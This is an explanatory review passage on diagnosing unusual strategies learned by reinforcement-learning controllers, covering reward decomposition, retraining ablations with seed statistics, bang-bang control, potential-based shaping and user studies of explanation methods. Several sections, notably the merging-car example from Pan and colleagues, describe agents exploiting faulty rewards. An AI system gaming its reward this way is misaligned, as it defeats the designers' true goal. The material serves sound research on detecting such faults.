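The network has one output for each of the next $N$ rewards and one for all later rewards. In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The separate predictions are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for going up, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for going down. Both routes total 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

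Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents, which have discrete actions, to make these predictions. In one set of runs, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers compared the predictions for firing and for doing nothing. The predicted reward came sooner with firing and a little later with doing nothing, after which the predictions were the same, so waiting would only have delayed the reward.

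That study did not test the method on torques, but it could help explain Hopper's dive at the end of a timed episode. Predictions made just before the dive should show rewards dropping to zero after the last permitted step, which would point to the time limit. A single Q-value would also be low, but it would not show when the rewards would stop.

Forty steps of prediction would cover two seconds of a HalfCheetah run. For longer periods, Towers and colleagues let each output predict the sum of several consecutive rewards, which requires fewer outputs but makes the timing less precise. They leave combining this method with named reward terms to future work. The two should be mathematically compatible, since each component Q-function is also a sum over time and splits in the same way.

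### When the predictions are wrong or out of date

Component Q-functions can contain obvious errors. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for some of HRA's penalty terms, although a penalty can never add reward. They traced these to small errors early in training, which the learning updates then amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues saw the predicted crash penalty in Lunar Lander drift above zero and corrected it by preventing positive values. Checking the signs is easy, but it can't detect errors in terms that can be either positive or negative.

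A Q-function's prediction can explain an action even when the prediction is wrong. If the Q-function wrongly predicts a large speed reward after a backflip, training will push the policy towards the backflip even though the policy never earns that reward. CrystalBox would not show this, because it estimates the rewards that the policy actually earns. Comparing the two sets of values, when both are available, is therefore useful, because a large disagreement on one term suggests that the training algorithm was using a mistaken estimate.

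Even accurate components apply only to the current policy. In the invented example, turning over has an advantage of 6, which includes −5 from posture. Multiplying the posture weight by more than 2.2 would reverse the preference, but it might not keep the runner upright after retraining, which could change all four values. The new runner might find another odd position that avoids most of the penalty. MacGlashan and colleagues give the same warning about changing the weights.

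Missing reward terms and features of the environment have no component of their own. An engineer can define a posture penalty with a weight of zero and estimate its component for the existing policy, which would show how much penalty the upside-down gait would incur. If a runner gains speed from an error in the physics simulator, the gain appears under forward speed, just as a gain from running well would.

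### Rewards without named terms

The Q-function can be split into components this way only if the reward is a sum of terms. If a designer multiplies speed by a score for upright posture, the two factors don't have separate components that add up to the whole Q-function. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) avoids this requirement. Its controller predicts the future totals of features that people have named, and a second network combines these predictions, not necessarily by adding them, into the values that determine its actions. The paper extends minimal sufficient explanations to such combinations. The designer still has to choose the features, so the explanation can't include a feature that nobody thought of.

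Other rewards are a single number with no named parts. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) describes a method that learns to divide such a reward into a sum. Many divisions add up correctly but are uninformative, so the method favors parts that an agent can obtain separately. If the reward comes from two objects, for example, the method should favor one part for each object over two parts that each contain half the reward for both. Someone must then work out what each part represents. A running machine's reward may also have few separable parts, because speed, energy use and ground contact all depend on the same movements.

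Rewards that a neural network has learned from people's preferences raise a further difficulty, because nobody knows exactly which behaviour they favour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2023) studied learned rewards on tasks that included simulated robot arms with continuous actions. Some of these rewards predicted new preferences almost perfectly, yet policies trained on them did poorly by the true reward. Irrelevant features that happened to accompany good behaviour, errors in the preferences, and missing information about the state all made the problem worse. The policies moved into situations that were unlike the reward's training data and in which the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

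In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explain a learned reward with an algorithm that takes part of a recorded run, finds an alternative, and shows both with their rewards. They tested this in a grid world with discrete actions, using another learned model in place of a human reader. After training on these examples, that model predicted the rewards of new runs more accurately, though not perfectly. For a runner with a learned reward, an engineer could compare two recordings at the same speed, one of it running on its feet and one of it moving on its back. A higher reward for the second would mean that the learned reward favors the odd posture itself, or something that changes with it, such as body height.

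## Would the strategy have appeared under a different reward?

An engineer who suspects that a reward term favours the upside-down gait can test this most directly by retraining the controller with that term changed. However, retraining takes a lot of compute, and a careless test can lead the engineer to blame the wrong cause.

### Setting up the test

The test has four steps:

1. Define the strategy precisely enough for a program to detect it, for example "the body is more than 90 degrees from upright for at least half of a test episode".
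2. Choose one reward term or environment feature and a new value for it.
3. Train several seeds with the old value and several with the new one, keeping the network size, exploration noise and length of training the same.
4. Count the runs in each group that show the strategy.

The engineer should compare behaviour rather than total reward, because removing a penalty raises the total even if every movement stays the same. The new controllers must also have learned the task. A runner that lies still isn't travelling on its back, but it doesn't show that changing the reward leads to a better gait.

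The size of the change matters too. Suppose that moving on the back earns 5,000 for speed and has a posture score of 800 to penalise, while the best upright run earns 4,600 and has nothing to penalise. If the posture penalty has weight $w$, the two ways of moving earn

$$5{,}000-800\,w\quad\text{and}\quad 4{,}600,$$

so the upright run is better only when $w$ is above 0.5. An engineer who compared weights of 0 and 0.4 could easily conclude that posture doesn't matter. Trying several weights would avoid this mistake.

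### Two causes that depend on each other

Suppose a hypothetical runner gets a reward for speed and, optionally, a penalty for energy use. An engineer trains it with 20 random seeds under each of four setups and counts how many of the resulting runners slide on their backs.

| | Energy penalty on | Energy penalty off |
|---|---|---|
| Episode continues after a fall | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Episode ends at a fall | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

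With the penalty on and no fall rule, 16 runners slide. Removing the penalty reduces this to 3, and adding a fall rule instead reduces it to 1. Two engineers who each tried one of these changes would name different causes, and both would have good evidence. If the fall rule were already in place, removing the penalty would have no effect.

Statisticians call this an *interaction*. They measure it by how much the effect of one factor depends on the other:

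$$(80\%-15\%)-(5\%-5\%)=65\text{ percentage points}.$$

The average effect of the penalty is 32.5 points, which doesn't match its effect in either row. In this example, sliding saves energy, but it is only possible if the runner can lie down without ending the episode. Neither the penalty nor the missing fall rule is the sole cause, so an accurate explanation has to mention both.

### How few seeds mislead

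Suppose that 6 of 10 runners travel on their backs under the original reward and 3 of 10 do so after a change. The change seems to have halved the problem. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. It takes the nine upside-down runners as given and deals them at random into two groups of ten, so the probability that $k$ of them land in the first group is

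$$P(k)=\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}\bigg/\binom{20}{9}.$$

Adding up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as six and three, in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.37. A change with no effect would therefore produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

The change may still have had an effect. If the strategy's true rates of appearance were 60% and 30%, the engineer would need roughly 50 seeds per group for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Ten seeds per group are enough to detect only large effects. If the strategy appears in six seeds in one group and none in the other, the p-value is 0.011, but with six and one it is 0.057.

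The absence of the strategy from a few training runs can also be misleading. If none of three runs produces it, the data are still compatible with it appearing in as many as 63% of runs. With ten runs, that limit falls to 26%. Testing each controller in a thousand more episodes wouldn't help, because each controller still represents only one training run.

### Why controllers choose extreme torques

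Many learned controllers switch between the largest torques in each direction and rarely use anything in between. This behavior, called *bang-bang control*, can wear out a real robot. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues investigated it with mathematics and retraining in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021).

Their argument starts with a machine that has one torque $a$ between −1 and 1. Its state $s$ changes according to

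$$\dot s=f(s)+g(s)\,a,$$

and it earns reward at the rate $r(s)-c(a)$, where $c(a)$ is the cost of using the torque. Let $p$ measure how much future reward a small change in each part of the state is worth. Then $k=p^{\mathsf T}g(s)$ is the future reward gained per unit of torque. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control, implies that the best torque at each moment maximises

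$$k\,a-c(a).$$

Without a penalty, this is linear in $a$, so its maximum is at one end of the range unless $k$ is zero.

| Cost of torque | Best torque | If $k=0.3$ | If $k=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 or −1, matching the sign of $k$ | 1 | 1 |
| Size of the torque | 0 if $k$ is between −1 and 1, otherwise 1 or −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Square of the torque | $k/2$, within the limits | 0.15 | 0.75 |

A squared cost therefore permits moderate torques, but only if its weight is large enough relative to $k$. With weight $w$, the best torque is $k/(2w)$, so at HalfCheetah's weight of 0.1 it reaches the torque limit once $k$ is 0.2. A controller trained with an energy penalty can still use extreme torques much of the time.

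This argument assumes continuous time and no randomness, and it describes the best policy, which training may not find. Seyde and colleagues therefore trained policies that could choose only the two extremes. These policies generally did about as well as ordinary ones across several simulated machines and four training algorithms. The ordinary policies also used mostly extreme torques on several machines, including a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot.

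The researchers then retrained controllers for those two machines with penalties on squared torque, changes in torque, or both. The torques became smaller and smoother, as the argument predicts. The new gaits were only slightly more robust to disturbances such as sensor noise, and the penalties could reduce the four-legged robot's performance on the original reward.

A penalty can also change what a controller discovers. In versions of the pole-balancing and walking tasks where rewards were rare, ordinary policies with a torque penalty learned to use little torque and never found the reward. Policies restricted to extreme torques solved the same tasks because they couldn't reduce their torque and kept moving. So if a strategy disappears when an engineer adds a penalty, it may score lower under the new reward, or the controller may have stopped exploring before finding it.

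### Energy use and natural gaits

An energy penalty made a four-legged robot's gait look more natural in experiments by Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. Their controllers set target positions for the 12 joints of a Unitree A1, first in simulation and then on the real robot. The reward was

$$r=-20\,\lvert v_x-v^{*}\rvert-v_y^2-\omega^2-0.04\,\tau^{\mathsf T}\dot q+20\,v^{*},$$

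where $v^{*}$ is the target speed, $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds, $\omega$ is the turning rate, and $\tau^{\mathsf T}\dot q$ is the mechanical power of the joints. The last term is a bonus for staying up. A robot that stands still loses $20v^{*}$ for missing the target speed and gains $20v^{*}$ from the bonus, so it earns about zero. Moving is worthwhile as long as it costs less energy than the bonus provides.

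Fu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each of three speeds. The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9, and bounced at 1.5, with all four feet leaving the ground. No reward term specified the order of the footsteps. When they removed the energy term, the simulated robots made rapid tapping movements at all three speeds.

They also kept the energy term and replaced the slightly bumpy training ground with a flat one. All ten training runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. Both the energy term and the bumps were therefore needed in this setup, and an engineer who varied only the reward would have missed the role of the bumps. The size of the interaction is unknown, however, because there are no results for flat ground without the energy term.

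The evidence for the flat ground is strong, since ten failures out of ten are unlikely unless most such runs fail. The evidence on the energy term is gait plots, not a count over seeds, but the behaviour changed so much that luck is a poor explanation. The rule for ending episodes probably contributed too. Training stopped an episode if the body dropped below 0.28 metres or tipped too far, which ruled out a gait on the back.

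Avoiding falls is another plausible reason for these gaits, besides saving energy. *DeepTransition* (2023), another study of learned four-legged movement, compared what improved when a robot changed gait. On flat ground, switching from a walk to a trot saved energy and made falls less likely. Across flat ground and a series of gaps, only fall avoidance consistently improved. This is compatible with Fu and colleagues' result, because an energy term can lead to a natural gait even if other terms would too.

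### Reward tests on recent robots

Roboticists often run *ablations*, in which they remove a component and train again to see whether it was necessary. Recent ablations of rewards for legged robots usually measure success rather than style of movement, so they give only partial answers about unusual strategies.

*RuN* (2025), a study of natural-looking humanoid movement, removed the reward terms for matching joint positions, matching joint speeds and doing the task, one at a time. Without the task term, the robot imitated the reference movements better but failed at the task. In *Gait in Eight* (2025), a physical four-legged robot fell half as often during training when penalties were added to the reward terms for following a target speed. That comparison supports the penalties as a group but doesn't identify which one reduced falls.

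*Physics-Guided Biomechanical Gait Adaptation for Humanoid Locomotion on Extreme Sloped Terrains* (2026) reports a clearer case of components that depend on each other. A humanoid first learned to balance on slopes. A second stage of training then added posture and gait rewards, along with an extra input for the network that estimates returns. Removing either addition made the robot slower, less robust or less able to keep its direction, and removing both made it fail completely. The policy from the first stage alone had a 100% success rate on the same 20-degree test, so the robot could cross the slope without these additions. Further training without them apparently destroyed that ability.

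Reward terms with tiny weights are still worth testing, because the weights multiply quantities with different units and so are a poor guide to each term's effect. *Acrobotics* (2025), a study of robot parkour, found that removing a penalty on changes in torque made almost no difference. It suggests, perhaps correctly, that this was because the penalty's weight was a million times smaller than the weight on changes in action.

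How much a reward term contributes depends on both its weight and the size of the quantity it multiplies. *SKATER* (Gu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward for a humanoid on inline skates that penalizes squared joint acceleration with a weight of 0.00000025 and squared change in action with a weight of 0.05, which is 200,000 times larger. The acceleration penalty can still be the larger of the two. It is 0.0625 if all 25 joints accelerate at 100 radians per second squared, while the action penalty is 0.0125 if all 25 actions change by 0.1. An engineer should therefore record how much each term contributes during a run before deciding which ones to test.

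### The same reward with a more capable controller

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept a faulty reward fixed and changed the controller. In one task the policy set the acceleration of a car joining a busy highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars.

Small networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. To see why this pays, suppose that 20 highway cars travel at 25 metres per second if nobody merges. If the ramp car does merge, they slow to 22 and it travels at 20. The average speeds are

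$$\frac{20\times25+0}{21}\approx23.8\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{20\times22+20}{21}\approx21.9.$$

Stopping earns more reward, although the people in the stopped car never get home.

Pan and colleagues tried nine faulty rewards in four tasks. In five of the nine, more capable controllers did worse on the true goal, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly as the network grew. Three of the abrupt changes were in traffic tasks with continuous acceleration, and the fourth was in a simulated epidemic where the controller chose among three discrete actions. The researchers acknowledge that larger networks don't always make more capable controllers, so they also varied other things, such as how finely the car could choose its acceleration. Finer control left the faulty reward about the same but made the true result worse.

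The faulty reward doesn't fully explain why the car stopped, because only some of the controllers trained on it exploited the fault. An engineer who retrains with a small network to save time might never see the strategy and could wrongly conclude that the reward is safe.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric reason for abrupt changes. In a task with finitely many states and actions, a policy's expected return is

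$$J=\sum_{s,a}\eta(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

where $\eta(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. All the possible values of $\eta$ form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never act at random. Stronger optimisation pushes the policy towards the best corner for the faulty reward. At first this may also improve the true result, until the path turns along an edge that leads away from it. A small change in the reward can also make a different corner the best one.

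In experiments with randomly generated rewards, performance on the true objective eventually declined in 19.3% of cases. These were small tasks with discrete actions, including grid worlds, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often this would happen in running machines.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

People who watch a machine often guess at its reward, for example by inferring an energy penalty from a smooth gait. Such guesses are unreliable because many different rewards have the same best policy. Doubling every weight in HalfCheetah's reward does not change which policy is best, and neither do some far less obvious changes.

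Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, and replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

without changing the best policy. The extra rewards largely cancel when added up over time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

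As $T$ grows, the first term on the right goes to zero for any bounded $\Phi$. The other term depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy.

Suppose that $\Phi$ is 10 times the runner's body height in metres and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Rising from 0.5 to 0.6 metres adds 0.94 to the reward, and sinking back subtracts 1.05. Together, the two steps lower the discounted total by 0.0995, exactly as much as staying at 0.5 metres for two steps. This extra reward has no effect on which policy is best, although someone who read it would probably think that it encourages the runner to stand up.

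Rewarding height itself at every step would be different from rewarding gains in height. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of learned locomotion, draws this distinction between rewarding the current value of the potential $\Phi$ and rewarding improvements in it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or scaling can alter the best policy in some environment.

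Whether a reward term changes the best policy also depends on how episodes end. A constant bonus $c$ for every step is the same as a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, so it can't affect the best policy if the run never ends. But if a fall ends the episode, the potential must be zero after the fall, so a constant bonus no longer fits the formula and favours policies that stay upright.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much the best behaviour reveals about a reward. Two rewards have the same best actions in every state if there is some function $\Psi$ for which

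$$\mathbb E\bigl[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\bigr]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality only for the actions that are best under the first reward. Here $\Psi$ acts as the value of each state under the second reward. Anyone can choose $\Psi$ freely, give the best actions just enough reward to reach equality, and give all other actions any smaller amount. The number of rewards that fit is therefore infinite, even with unlimited data.

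Recordings give less information about the reward than the full policy does, because they don't show what the policy would do in states it never visits. Videos of a runner on its back would therefore leave the reward for standing very uncertain. These results also assume that the policy is the best one for its reward. The upside-down runner's policy was not, so its behaviour is even weaker evidence about its reward.

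Skalse and colleagues note that behaviour from several environments can narrow down the possible rewards. Their theorems concern tasks with finitely many states and actions. The basic problem applies to torques too, though, because the cancellation in the potential formula doesn't depend on the type of action.

A potential-based reward term can affect what a controller learns even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, adding such a term has the same effect on learning as starting with different Q-values. Retraining without the term might therefore eliminate the upside-down gait. The term would then be a cause of the gait in that setup, but it would not have made the gait more rewarding relative to other gaits.

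### The cost of retraining and cheaper substitutes

One training run by Fu and colleagues used 1.5 billion time steps and took about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The skating humanoid's reward has 22 terms. Training ten seeds with the full reward and ten with each term removed would take 230 runs, or about 230 days at that speed. Testing every pair of terms would add 231 setups.

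These tests take much less time when the reward is simpler and training is faster. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) uses fewer than ten reward terms, while earlier humanoid rewards often had more than 20. With nine terms and 15 minutes per run, the same set of single-term tests would take 25 hours. An engineer can also remove half of the terms at once, then split whichever half changes the strategy when removed. This saves runs, but it can miss the terms responsible if either of two terms is enough to produce the strategy and each half contains one of them.

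*Fine-tuning* takes even less compute, because the engineer changes the reward and continues training the existing policy instead of starting again. If an upside-down runner gets up after the engineer adds a posture penalty, the engineer has found a fix but hasn't shown that the lack of a penalty caused the gait. Extra training or renewed exploration might have had the same effect. Continuing to train a second copy with the old reward would help check this.

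A negative result is even harder to interpret. The runner may stay on its back because every small change to its wiggle earns less, even though a new runner trained with the posture penalty would never have learned to wiggle. The starting point made a difference when Fu and colleagues trained one controller for a range of speeds. Trained from scratch, the controller learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted even at high speed, where trotting wastes energy. When they first trained it to imitate the three single-speed controllers and gradually withdrew that guidance, it kept all three gaits.

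The engineer can learn more by fine-tuning two runners with the same reward, one that runs on its back and one that runs on its feet. If each keeps its gait, the reward supports both, and the original gait probably came from how training began. If both end up on their backs, the reward or the environment favours that position, at least among the gaits that further training can reach.

Resuming training from an earlier saved copy of the policy is a compromise. If a runner first flipped over after 200,000 time steps, the engineer could resume from the copy saved at 150,000 steps, using several seeds under each reward. A clear difference in how often the runners flip under each reward would show that the reward term mattered while the flip was emerging. If all the runners flip regardless of the reward, the cause may lie in the first 150,000 steps, which the engineer can test only by training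 from scratch.

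## Do explanations lead people to the right cause?

Because retraining takes a lot of compute, an engineer will usually look at a saliency map or a chart of expected rewards first, and retrain only to check the most likely cause. This saves work only if people draw the right conclusions from the explanation. Researchers can test this by building an agent whose reward or fault they already know, showing people an explanation, and counting how often they identify that reward or fault. Few have run such tests, and Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

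### Guessing an agent's reward

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman, which has a few discrete actions. Each agent had a different reward:

- 1 for each dot eaten
- 1 for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue
- 0.5 for each time step survived
- −0.5 for each time step survived, so that the best plan is to lose a life quickly

One hundred people from an online panel each answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. A *training video* showed what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. A *reward forecast* gave the reward the agent predicted for each of the next 40 steps, in words and as a chart. The other two explanations were a saliency map and a sentence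 naming the agent's next action.

| Explanation | Right answers | Right when confident | Ease (1 to 5) | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25%. Someone who guesses all four answers for one kind of explanation gets at least three right with probability

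$$4\left(\tfrac14\right)^3\tfrac34+\left(\tfrac14\right)^4\approx 5\%,$$

so about 5 of the 100 people should manage it by luck. With the training video, 44 did. With the reward forecast 9 did, with the next action 8, and with the saliency map 5.

The training video is also the explanation most like watching the agent play. Towers and colleagues had no comparison group that watched the finished agent without an explanation, so their result may show mainly that watching behaviour is useful.

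Saliency maps came last. The difference between their 22.5% accuracy and the 25% expected from guessing is small enough to be chance, so the maps may have been useless rather than harmful. But the wrong answers had a pattern, in that the most common answer for each of the four agents was wrong. For instance, when the agent was trying to lose a life, people said it was trying to eat dots in 37 of 100 answers. Towers and colleagues suggest that a person can read a saliency map correctly only if the same parts of the screen matter for the same goals to both the person and the network.

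The reward forecast worked well for only one agent. People were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, and about 30% of the time on average for the other three. This is probably because only that agent ever received negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus sign could identify it. To tell the other three apart, people had to work out from the size and timing of the rewards whether they came from dots, from pills and ghosts, or from staying alive. An engineer who wrote the reward might well do this better than a member of the public. The minus sign would not help with HalfCheetah, because its predicted rewards are positive in either position.

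Naming the next action also seemed to work for the agent that was trying to survive, with 46.5% of answers correct. Much of that is probably due to a bias toward answering "survive". People who saw this explanation chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers (36%) across all agents. Choosing it at random at that rate would give the right answer for the surviving agent 36% of the time.

People were poor judges of whether their answers were right. They were confident or very confident in 220 of the 400 answers based on the next action, but only 28% of those answers were correct. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the training video. Ratings of ease and understanding were also a poor guide. People rated the reward forecast the hardest to use and understand, yet it came second in accuracy.

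The study asked only four questions per explanation, and some participants said the task or the explanations confused them. Towers and colleagues would add more questions and attention checks if they ran the study again. Better instructions might raise all the scores, but they seem unlikely to make the saliency maps effective.

### Reward bars in two earlier studies

Bar charts of component Q-functions, or *reward bars*, have done better than saliency maps, though also only with discrete actions. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two rewards an agent gave more weight to. In one experiment, 127 people judged simulated cars on a highway, and in another, 159 people judged Pacman agents. Participants saw either moments when the choice of action mattered a lot or moments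 picked at random, with or without reward bars.

The bars improved accuracy in both experiments, but showing carefully chosen moments helped only in Pacman. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so its priorities are fairly hard to tell apart.

| Moments shown | With reward bars | Without reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Important ones | 55% | 26% |
| Random ones | 44% | 18% |

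The Pacman result is weaker evidence than it looks. Pacman meets far more ordinary pills than ghosts, so the size of each reward doesn't determine which one an agent will pursue. Septon and colleagues therefore used the agents' actions and Q-values to decide the right answers. The reward bars show those same Q-values, so people who saw them had some of the information used to decide the answers. The highway experiment has less of this problem because each car's priorities followed the order of its reward weights. Neither confidence nor satisfaction rose with accuracy in either experiment.

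*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared reward bars with saliency maps. In a laboratory, 124 people with no background in AI watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack something in one of four parts of the map. People predicted its choice, then saw what it did along with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

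Of the three groups that saw explanations, only the one that saw both kinds scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, reward bars made a clear difference (p = 0.012) and saliency maps a doubtful one (p = 0.086). But seeing both slowed people down by more than the sum of the delays from each kind alone. At three of the decisions, the group with both predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best.

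Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a real fault in the agent. Its Q-functions predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts, although the trained agent attacked a friend only when it had no alternative. This is encouraging, but the eight were a small share of the roughly 60 people who saw reward bars, and they noticed the wrong predictions, not the cause. The researchers traced the fault to the learning algorithm, SARSA, which learns values for the agent as it behaves in training. The agent sometimes attacked at random during training, and the values it learned then stayed in place after the random attacks stopped. Explaining the mistaken penalty shown in a reward bar requires knowing how SARSA works.

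The prediction results are less encouraging for explaining unusual strategies. When the agent made a choice that went against people's intuition, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, all four groups did no better than guessing. People seem to have predicted what they would have done themselves.

### Finding what changed in a kitchen

The studies above concern an agent's goals, but in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked people to find out what had gone wrong when an agent failed. Their agent collects ingredients and makes coffee in a grid world with discrete actions. The researchers trained it in one fixed layout until it had largely memorised it, then altered an object and recorded the failure.

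The explanation is a picture of the world as it would have had to look for the agent to act correctly. It uses two learned models. The forward model,

$$P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

predicts what follows an action. The reverse model,

$$P(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t),$$

learns from recordings played backwards and predicts what came before. If the agent turned left and the user wanted it to go right, the forward model predicts the result of going right, and the reverse model works back from that result to a state in which the agent would normally have gone right.

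All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. Thirty-seven of the participants also saw a generated picture with each snapshot. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers did | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
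| Moved a needed object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a needed object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a needed object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

Overall, the odds of a right answer were 5.1 times as high with the pictures, and the difference was significant for each of the four failures. This is the largest benefit in any of these studies. People who had the pictures took no longer, and they reported more trust and less mental effort.

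The test favoured the method, however. The generated picture reflects the layout the agent has memorised, so it comes close to showing the kitchen before anyone tampered with it. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much, but the researchers didn't test one. They also made sure one of the snapshots showed the moment the agent first went wrong, which an engineer would normally have to find.

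The case most like an unusual strategy is the one in which the agent had come to rely on an object the recipe didn't need. Even with the pictures, only 10 of 37 people got this case right. The pictures also describe only a finished policy, so they can't show why the agent came to rely on that object.

### Correcting a robot arm

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used a real robot arm, whose movements are continuous, to carry a mug across a table. An algorithm estimates the arm's reward from human demonstrations, instead of a designer writing it. The reward is a weighted sum of four features: how upright the mug is, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. If the demonstrations neglect one feature, its estimated weight will be unreliable.

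Twelve people each tried to repair two such rewards, one that neglected the person and one that neglected the laptop, by moving the arm through three new demonstrations. They did this under three conditions. In one, they got no guidance. In another, the arm first performed the movement its current reward favoured. In the third, the experimenter read out a sentence naming the feature the robot was uncertain about.

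| Guidance | Change in performance by the true reward |
|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Watching the arm | −0.016 |
| Naming the feature | +0.021 |

These changes are small on the normalised performance scale, but the advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant (p < 0.001). That advantage came largely from the algorithm, which treated the new demonstrations as being about the feature the experimenter had named and weighted them accordingly. Without this weighting, the change after naming the feature was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. With the weighting applied to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

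The researchers supplied the named feature, so it was always the right one, and the experiment doesn't test whether a tool can find a faulty reward term. People who had to find the problem by watching the arm move often chose to correct the wrong feature, even though they knew all four in advance. A posture term missing from a HalfCheetah reward would be harder to identify, because the engineer would have no list that includes it.

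Some participants were also confused when the explanation named the right feature. When told that the robot was unsure about its distance from the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept the arm as far away as they could. Five participants preferred the sentence, five preferred watching the arm and two preferred no guidance, so the condition that worked best was not a clear favourite. Participants reported about the same workload for all three.

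### Which measure matters for an unusual strategy?

These studies measure success differently, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) tests a method of the same name for generating counterfactual states. For a given state, the method looks for another that the agent can easily reach and would probably act differently in. In a small grid world with discrete actions, 63 people who saw these states correctly predicted the agent's next action 76% of the time. The 58 people who saw states from an older method were right 71% of the time, a significant difference, and found their explanations less useful.

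The same people then had to tell apart two agents with different rewards. One agent went around walls to save effort, and the other chopped through them to save time. People who had seen RACCER's states picked the right agent 53% of the time, compared with 59% for the older method. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Predicting single actions better had not helped people recognise what the agent was trained to do.

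Gyevnar and Towers compare several measures of this kind. The table applies the main ones to a runner that travels on its back.

| Measure | What the participant must answer | Use for the upside-down runner |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will the controller do now? | Little; someone could predict every torque without knowing why the gait arose |
| Goal | Which reward was it trained on? | Little; the same reward can produce either gait |
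| Change of state | What would have to be different for it to act differently? | Some; it tests what the finished gait depends on |
| Planted fault | What did the researchers change? | Most, if they changed the reward, environment or training |
| Satisfaction | How good was the explanation? | None on its own |

Predicting the next action is awkward in continuous control because an action may consist of six torques, each of which can take any value in a range. Gyevnar and Towers therefore suggest offering people a small selection of possible actions. For a running robot, short clips of the next half-second would be easier to judge than numbers. Gyevnar and Towers also consider asking people to predict the agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing a bridge, but there is no agreed way to determine the true sub-goal. Answers would have to be marked against somebody's opinion, which is a poor basis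 for judging explanations of behaviour that nobody expected.

Naming the controller's goal is less relevant than it looks, because an engineer investigating an unusual strategy usually already knows the reward function. The difficulty is working out which part of the reward function, if any, is responsible for the strategy.

### What a test with a planted reward fault would need

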